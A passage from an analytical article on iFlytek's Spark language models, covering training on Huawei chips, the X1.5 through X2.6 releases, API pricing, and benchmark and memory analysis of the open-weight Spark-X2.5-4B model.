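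Liu also admitted that using Chinese chips could add three months to a model's development. Slower training alone doesn't easily explain the delay, since at 73% efficiency, a run that takes 90 days on Nvidia chips would take about 123, or one month longer. Some of the remaining time probably goes into software, since Jiang reports that Liu was comparing the Chinese chips with Nvidia's chips and their mature programming tools. Liu accepted the delay to protect against losing access to imported chips. He had some reason to, because that April the Trump administration moved to restrict exports to China of the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

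### Outside evidence on X1

In June 2025 Beijing News gave six reasoning models the English essay from that year's university entrance examination in Beijing. The task was to write an email of about 100 words to a foreign friend, with a proposal for a United Nations youth campaign and reasons for it. The newspaper turned on each model's reasoning mode and turned off its web search. Two English teachers, one from Beijing and one from Shenzhen, marked the essays out of 20 without knowing which model wrote each one.

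| | Beijing teacher | Shenzhen teacher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark X1 | 20 | 19 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Baidu Ernie X1 | 19 | 18 | 18.5 |
| Alibaba Qwen3 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| OpenAI o3 | 14 | 15 | 14.5 |
| Tencent Hunyuan T1 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

X1 came first, with a proposal for a worldwide network of young people working on climate projects. It beat R1 by half a mark, and the two models would have tied if the Beijing teacher had not taken a mark off R1 for clearly exceeding the word limit. R1 wrote about 130 words and X1 about 90.

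The teachers agreed closely, so the difference between the top three and the bottom two probably reflects more than one marker's taste. But each model wrote only one essay, and another topic could have changed the order. The teachers also rewarded the habits of a Chinese examination. o3 lost marks for starting without any background, ending without good wishes and writing "This works", which the Beijing teacher found too colloquial, though a foreign friend might not have minded. The result is still encouraging for Spark, given how badly V3.0 had done in English in the Hong Kong test, but it has little bearing on mathematics, where iFlytek had made its main claims.

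Jiang and colleagues did not include X1 in their larger test of August 2025. In that test, R1 scored 89.5, 12 points more than the general-purpose Spark 4.0 Ultra, so X1 would have needed to improve on 4.0 Ultra by that much to match R1.

Nine Chinese developers had both a reasoning model and a general-purpose one in the test. Baidu had the largest gain from reasoning, with Ernie X1-Turbo scoring eight points higher than Ernie 4.5-Turbo. DeepSeek gained 4.5 points and SenseTime gained nothing, while the reasoning models of Zhipu, Stepfun and Moonshot scored lower than those companies' general-purpose ones. The average gain across the nine was under one point. These comparisons are rough, because some of the reasoning models were smaller or older than the general-purpose ones, and X1 may have been built from a stronger model than 4.0 Ultra. But a 12-point gain would have been 50% larger than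 Baidu's, which is a reason to want a score before accepting that X1 matched R1 outside mathematics.

### X1.5, November 2025

iFlytek released X1.5 on 6 November 2025. It is a mixture of experts with 293 billion parameters, of which 30 billion are active for each token, according to Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils "Spark X1.5" Deep Reasoning Model* (2025). Compared with the 70-billion-parameter X1, the total had quadrupled, but the active part was less than half as large. X1.5 could therefore store more knowledge and still do less arithmetic per token, provided that the buyer had enough memory to hold it. iFlytek said that it fitted on a single Ascend server. X1.5 also combined fast and slow thinking in one model, so that it need not spend two minutes on a simple question.

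Training a mixture of experts puts even more load on the links between chips. The experts, which are separate blocks of parameters, sit on different chips, so each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back many times. Several reports misread iFlytek's figure for the efficiency of this training. taibo.cn's *IFlytek releases Spark X1.5 deep reasoning model* (2025) reports it separately from a claim about language performance. In training a mixture of experts on Chinese hardware, iFlytek had reached over 93% of the efficiency of international competitors. X1.5 supported more than 130 languages, and its overall performance in them was over 95% of GPT-5's.

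KrASIA's *iFlytek unveils Spark X1.5 model* turns the first into "more than 93% of international benchmark performance", as if X1.5 had nearly equalled foreign models in tests, and reports the second as 95% of GPT-5's overall capability. Pandaily has a similar slip. It describes a rise from 25% to 84% as a gain in reasoning efficiency that made the model's problem-solving more stable. The starting point of 25% is the one Liu had given for the Ascend 910B against the A800, so this is most likely a later figure for the same chip. The percentages in circulation then look like this:

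| Figure | What it probably measures | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to nearly 80% | Training reasoning models on the Ascend 910B | Nvidia, chip not named | tech360.tv |
| 25% to 73% | Training on the Ascend 910B | Nvidia A800 | Ben Jiang |
| 25% to 84% | Training on Ascend chips | Not named | Pandaily |
| Over 93% | Training a mixture of experts | "International competitors" | taibo.cn |
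| Over 95% | X1.5's multilingual ability | GPT-5 | taibo.cn |

Only the last row concerns something a user would notice. Its claim covers only languages, so it does not show whether GPT-5 had widened OpenAI's general lead, as Liu had predicted.

Pandaily reports that X1.5 matched leading foreign models in six areas, including mathematics, reasoning and coding, and ranked first on the 2025 AIME. The questions had been public since February, so X1.5's training data may have included them. By the time X1.5 was released, the strongest models were also solving nearly all of them, so first place could depend on one or two questions.

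### X2, X2.5 and X2.6

X2 followed in February 2026. TMTPost's *iChina's Flytek Launches Spark X2 Large Model* describes it as on a par with the world's best models, especially in mathematics, reasoning, language understanding and agent work (multi-step tasks that use tools such as a browser or code editor). The report names no rival and gives no score, so this claim is even harder to check than iFlytek's 2025 claim for X1, which at least named the models X1 was supposed to equal. In June iFlytek added X2-VL, a multimodal model.

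The large X2.5 came out on 7 September 2026. Like X1.5, it has 293 billion parameters, 30 billion of them active, and iFlytek aimed it mainly at coding and agents, according to 每日经济新闻's *讯飞星火X2.5正式发布，基于全国产算力完成全流程训练及推理* (2026). Because the size is unchanged, any improvement since November 2025 must have come from the training, the data or the details of the design. iFlytek again trained and ran the model entirely on Chinese hardware. *讯飞星火X2.5发布，重点提升代码与智能体能力* (赵, 2026) adds that the company was still working on the difficulty of training with very long sequences on Chinese chips.

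The size of a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, matters for agents because they have to keep track of everything they have read and done. LLM Reference's *Spark X2.5 293B* (2026) lists a window of 256,000 tokens for X2.5. X2.6, which followed on 22 October, has a window of one million.

*科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6，端侧4B小模型本地处理敏感信息* (吕, 2026) reports iFlytek's claim that new ways of dividing long tasks among the chips made training X2.6 on very long contexts about four times as efficient. The company also says running the model became 4.5 times as efficient, partly because it spread the intermediate results that a model keeps for earlier tokens over four levels of storage. Training took two to three months, and X2.6 appeared only 45 days after X2.5, so iFlytek must have started on it before X2.5 was out.

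In April, iFlytek had said it would release a flagship model on the Ascend 950, a newer Huawei chip, in October. It did not disclose which chip it used for X2.6, so it is unclear whether it kept to that plan.

The main novelty in X2.6 is that it divides work between a large model in the cloud and a small one, with four billion parameters, on the user's own device. In a demonstration, the small model found the names, bank details and sums of money in a contract and replaced some of them before the large model reviewed the text. Liu expects the device to handle about 60% of uses alone and the cloud 10%, with the two sharing the rest. iFlytek says the share of tasks the device can complete has risen from 12.8% to over 40%, but Lü notes that the company did not explain how it calculated these figures.

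People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026) reports that X2.6 matched leading systems on several benchmarks, again by iFlytek's account. Neither that article nor 吕's gives a rank for X2.6 on any independent index of AI models, and the reports by 赵 and 每日经济新闻 give none for X2.5. Liu said at the launch that Spark performs better in schools, hospitals, courts and state-owned companies than its public benchmark scores suggest. That could well be true, given iFlytek's long experience in those fields, and customers would care about it more than about olympiad problems. To show it, iFlytek would have to let someone else test Spark and its rivals on the same hospital records or court files and publish the results.

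## What developers can use: the API, coding tools and downloadable models

Developers can send requests to a Spark model on iFlytek's servers and pay by the token, or they can download the weights of a few smaller models and run them on their own machines.

### The hosted service

The main route to the hosted models is iFlytek's open platform. A developer's program sends text through an API, or programming interface, and receives the model's answer. The large X2.5 was on the platform by 7 September 2026, according to 每日经济新闻. iFlytek charges separately for input, output and cached input, meaning text that its servers have recently processed and can reuse. 吕 reports the prices in October 2026, when both large models were on temporary discount:

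| Yuan per million tokens | X2.5 | X2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Cached input | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Output | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Discount | 70% | 40% |
| Output without the discount | about 12 | about 6 |

The cached price matters most for agents, which reread nearly everything at each step. A 50-step job that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 1,000 at each step would cost about 0.66 yuan on X2.6 and 0.96 yuan on X2.5 if the servers can reuse the input after the first step. Without caching, the input alone would cost 4.5 yuan on X2.6.

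Once the discounts end, output from X2.6 will cost half as much as output from X2.5, although the models are the same size. The lower price fits iFlytek's claim that it has made X2.6 much cheaper to run, but a company can also cut prices just to win customers.

Small models are also available on the servers. iFlytek offered X2.6-4B, the small counterpart to X2.6, free for a limited time. Its two small X2.5 models are on Xingchen MaaS, a model rental platform, as China Science Daily reported at their launch.

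iFlytek earned 385 million yuan from its model API and MaaS platform in 2025, 263% more than the year before, which implies about 106 million in 2024. Growth slowed to about 70% in the first half of 2026. The open platform as a whole, which sells much more than access to language models, took in 3.7 billion yuan in those six months. A full year of model sales in 2025 came to only about a tenth of that.

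iFlytek's counts of developers have the same problem of scope. Its "ecosystem" had 11.87 million developers on 23 October 2026, according to 东方财富网's *科大讯飞首发星辰TaaS平台* (2026). That is not a count of people who use Spark, since iFlytek was offering speech technology long before it had a language model, and it doesn't show how many of the 11.87 million are still active. A narrower figure comes from iFlytek's 2026 developer competition, for which 科大讯飞 (2026) counted 52,120 teams from 351 cities. They had four and a half months to work on 108 set problems or enter a separate Spark Cup. This at least counts people who signed up for something recent, though not everyone who enters a competition finishes.

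### Coding tools

The coding functions that iFlytek presented with V2.0 and iFlyCode in August 2023 left a person in charge of each step, but its newer tools do more of the work on their own. SparkLLM, the team that publishes the recent small models, offers AStudio and Loomy for software development, everyday office work and complex professional tasks. It describes both as harnesses, software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task step by step.

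SparkLLM has adapted its small models to work in two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers can run the model through a local server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so programs written for OpenAI's models need little change.

### The 13-billion-parameter models

iFlytek released the weights of iFlytekSpark-13B on 30 January 2024, the same day as V3.5. With 13 billion parameters, it was roughly an eighth of V3.5's size. At two bytes per parameter it takes up 26 gigabytes, which fits on one large AI chip.

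iFlytek built it with MindSpore, Huawei's software for designing and training neural networks, which reportedly made the training 40% more efficient. A gain of that size would shorten a 90-day run to about 64 days. It also gave developers with Huawei chips a Chinese model that already worked with Huawei's software.

Two later models of the same size are Spark-Chemistry-X1-13B, for chemistry, and Spark-Scilit-X1-13B, for academic work. Spark-Scilit helps people read papers, translates them, polishes their English and writes reviews. It can answer at once or reason first, and it handles up to 32,000 tokens. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the legal notices.

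科大讯飞 published human ratings of Scilit and four rivals on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Scilit-X1-13B | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with reading papers | 4.04 | 4.01 | 4.10 | 3.98 | 4.06 |
| Academic translation | 4.18 | 4.12 | 4.22 | 4.04 | 4.08 |
| Polishing English | 4.22 | 3.98 | 4.28 | 4.11 | 4.20 |
| Writing reviews | 3.88 | 3.68 | 4.01 | 3.50 | 3.70 |

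Scilit scored above R1 and below o3 on all four tasks. Its leads over R1 in polishing English (0.24) and writing reviews (0.20) are large enough to take seriously, but its 0.03 lead in reading papers could easily be chance. iFlytek doesn't say how many raters there were or how many answers they marked. Still, coming this close to o3 is a good result for a specialized model with 13 billion parameters, and the table is more believable because iFlytek included the losses.

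iFlytek doesn't say which chips it used to train Scilit. It ran the model for these tests on a single Nvidia A100.

### How Spark-X2.5-4B works

On 1 September 2026, six days before the large X2.5, SparkLLM released the weights of two general-purpose models, Spark-X2.5-4B and Spark-X2.5-1.7B, with about 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Both are available under the Apache 2.0 licence, and iFlytek intends them for phones, computers, household devices and robots.

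According to XHToken's *Spark-X2.5*, SparkLLM trained the models on Huawei Ascend clusters with about 20 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic publications, code and encyclopaedias. That is nearly 5,000 tokens per parameter for the 4B model. Training a small model for so long is expensive, but the developer pays only once, and every user gets a model that is cheap to run. In a further stage, SparkLLM trained the models on hundreds of billions of tokens to handle texts of up to a million tokens.

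SparkLLM then used trial and error to train specialist models in language understanding, reasoning, programming, tool use and following instructions. It merged them into one model using MOPD, which usually stands for multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own answer to a programming problem, for example, and the programming specialist scores each token by how likely it would have been to produce it. Training then makes the final model more likely to produce the tokens the specialist favours. This corrects the mistakes the final model makes in its own answers, which it might never encounter if it trained only on the specialist's finished answers.

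The design also saves memory. Each layer of a language model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it reads, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. In an ordinary "full-attention" layer, this store grows with the text. X2.5-4B has one full-attention layer for every three that look back only 512 tokens and can discard older keys and values.

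litert-community's *Spark-X2.5-4B*, an outside conversion of the model for phones and laptops, gives the dimensions needed to work out the saving. The model has 36 layers, 9 of them full. Each layer stores a key and a value for each of four heads, with 256 numbers in each. At 16-bit precision a number takes two bytes, so one token takes up

2 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per layer.

For a text of 1,048,576 tokens, the totals are:

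- 36 full layers: 36 × 1,048,576 × 4,096 bytes ≈ 155 GB
- 9 full layers: 9 × 1,048,576 × 4,096 bytes ≈ 39 GB
- 27 short layers: 27 × 512 × 4,096 bytes ≈ 0.06 GB

The short layers use almost no memory, so the model needs about a quarter of the memory, but only nine layers can access information from early in a long document.

*HER Hack-Astron #5*, a user's test on Hugging Face, agrees with this calculation. The user ran a compressed copy of the model on a Linux machine with no graphics chip and set it up for 32,768 tokens. It used 3.73 GiB of memory (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), compared with 7.03 GiB when every layer stored the whole text. The difference is 3.30 GiB, close to the calculated 3.32 GiB.

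iFlytek presented the pair as the first on-device models with a built-in million-token window, according to 快科技's *科大讯飞星火X2.5-4B、1.7B开源* (2026). But 39 GB for the stored text and about 8 GB for the weights is far more than a phone has, and more than most laptops have. litert-community's version for phones and laptops stops at 4,096 tokens. The saving is more useful at moderate lengths, where it lets an ordinary computer read a long manual in one go.

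### How well X2.5-4B performs

SparkLLM compared the model with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma4 on 21 tests. Some of the results follow. An asterisk marks scores that SparkLLM took from published model cards or papers.

| Test | X2.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions) | 65.1 | 50.3* | 66.1* | 37.4 |
| τ²-bench (customer service with tools) | 75.1 | 79.9* | 79.1* | 69.0* |
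| τ³-bench (its successor) | 30.4 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 40.9 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 44.4 | 29.4* | 33.8* | 21.9* |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 41.6 | 38.8* | 53.1* | 44.2* |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 34.7 | 24.0 | 32.7* | 39.8 |
| Gaokao 2026 (mathematics, out of 150) | 133.4 | 130.3 | 135.5 | 130.6 |
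| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 90.7 | 83.0 | 88.2 | 82.1* |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 93.0 | 89.8* | 91.5* | 94.8 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 56.3 | 57.0* | 63.0* | 55.3* |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 12.3 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 13.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 67.4 | 67.2 | 77.2 | 72.8 |

X2.5-4B beat Qwen3.5-4B, the rival closest to it in size, on 19 of the 21 tests. It also beat the much larger Qwen3.5-9B on 14, and Gemma4-12B on 14 of the 19 tests for which that model has a score. Several of its losses to the larger models were in factual knowledge, as expected of a small model with fewer parameters to store facts in. Its loss on long documents is more of a concern, because its context window is its main selling point. Qwen3.5-4B scored slightly higher there, and Qwen3.5-9B scored almost seven points higher.

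Spark did better against scores that SparkLLM supplied for its rivals than against scores that were already public, a distinction the asterisks mark. Against Qwen3.5-4B, Spark won five of the seven tests with public scores and all 14 of the others. Against Qwen3.5-9B, it won four of eight on public scores and ten of 13 on the rest. The newer tests may reward the agent skills Spark was trained for, so the gap doesn't show that SparkLLM handicapped its rivals. But a developer knows how to get the best out of its own model and may not know how to do so for another company's, so the public scores are the safer guide.

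X2.5-4B's SWE-Bench results look odd because it scored higher on Pro (44.4) than on Verified (41.6), although Pro is meant to be the harder set. Both benchmarks test whether a model can fix real problems in existing software. Qwen3.5-9B scored about 19 points lower on Pro than on Verified, and Gemma4-12B about 22 points lower. The smaller model in the same family as X2.5-4B also scored lower on Pro, with 10.4 against 28.3 on Verified.

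SparkLLM may have trained the 4B model on problems similar to those in Pro, in which case its score of 44.4 on that test overstates its ability. Or something may have gone wrong with the Verified run, in which case its score of 41.6 understates it. The model's 53.3 on a third set, SWE-Bench Multilingual, gives the second explanation some support, since Qwen3.5-9B and the 1.7B Spark both scored lower on that set than on Verified. The weights are public, so somebody could settle this by rerunning both tests.

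At the launch, iFlytek said that X2.5-4B could match cloud models two to three times its size at writing and completing code. In the company's own table, X2.5-4B beat Qwen3.5-9B on three of the four coding tests and split them evenly with Gemma4-12B. iFlytek also reported that the 1.7B model carried out 90.3% of commands correctly in a smart-home test, in 0.85 seconds on average.

Outside tests so far have been small. litert-community gave the 4B model 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, and it solved 94. Six answers hit the length limit before the model finished reasoning, which probably explains the misses. Two compressed versions also scored 94, but only after the converters raised the precision of the graphics chip's calculations. At the software's default precision, one of them scored 84.

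The user with the Linux machine got worse results with code. The task was to write a short Python function that picks out the address, the requested page and a few other items from a line of a web server's log. With reasoning on, the model used all 800 tokens it was allowed on reasoning, which took almost four minutes, and wrote no code. With reasoning off, it wrote a function that put the wrong text under two of the headings, so it failed both of the valid test lines. This was one task on a heavily compressed copy, so it is weak evidence about the full model's ability, but it does show that a reasoning model on a slow machine needs a lot of time and a generous length limit.

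### Who publishes the weights, and which ones

SparkLLM, which uses the account name XHToken on Hugging Face, belongs to iFlytek. 快科技 reports that the two models were published by Ciyuan Xinghuo, roughly "Token Spark", which was a wholly owned iFlytek subsidiary at the time of the launch. iFlytek set the company up in Hefei on 9 June 2026 with registered capital of one billion yuan and Liu Qingfeng as its legal representative, according to 东方财富网's *合肥词元星火科技有限公司成立 注册资本10亿* (2026).

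The subsidiary moved quickly to make the small models easy to run. The release log in SparkLLM's *Spark-X2.5* (2026) lists compressed versions on 4 September, a phone app on 11 September and support in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, on 15 September. It has since added Spark-X2.6-4B, which has the same architecture as X2.5-4B but better training in the later stages.

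None of iFlytek's public repositories contains a flagship model. In early September, all ten models on SparkLLM's Hugging Face page were versions of the small 4B and 1.7B models, and SparkLLM calls the wider Spark family proprietary. iFlytek put the large X2.5 on its platform without releasing the weights, and there is no sign that it has released those of V3.5, V4.0 or X1.

Developers need iFlytek's servers or a private agreement with the company to build on the best Spark model. Researchers can still test the large models through the API, but iFlytek can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time, so later tests may not have access to the same version.
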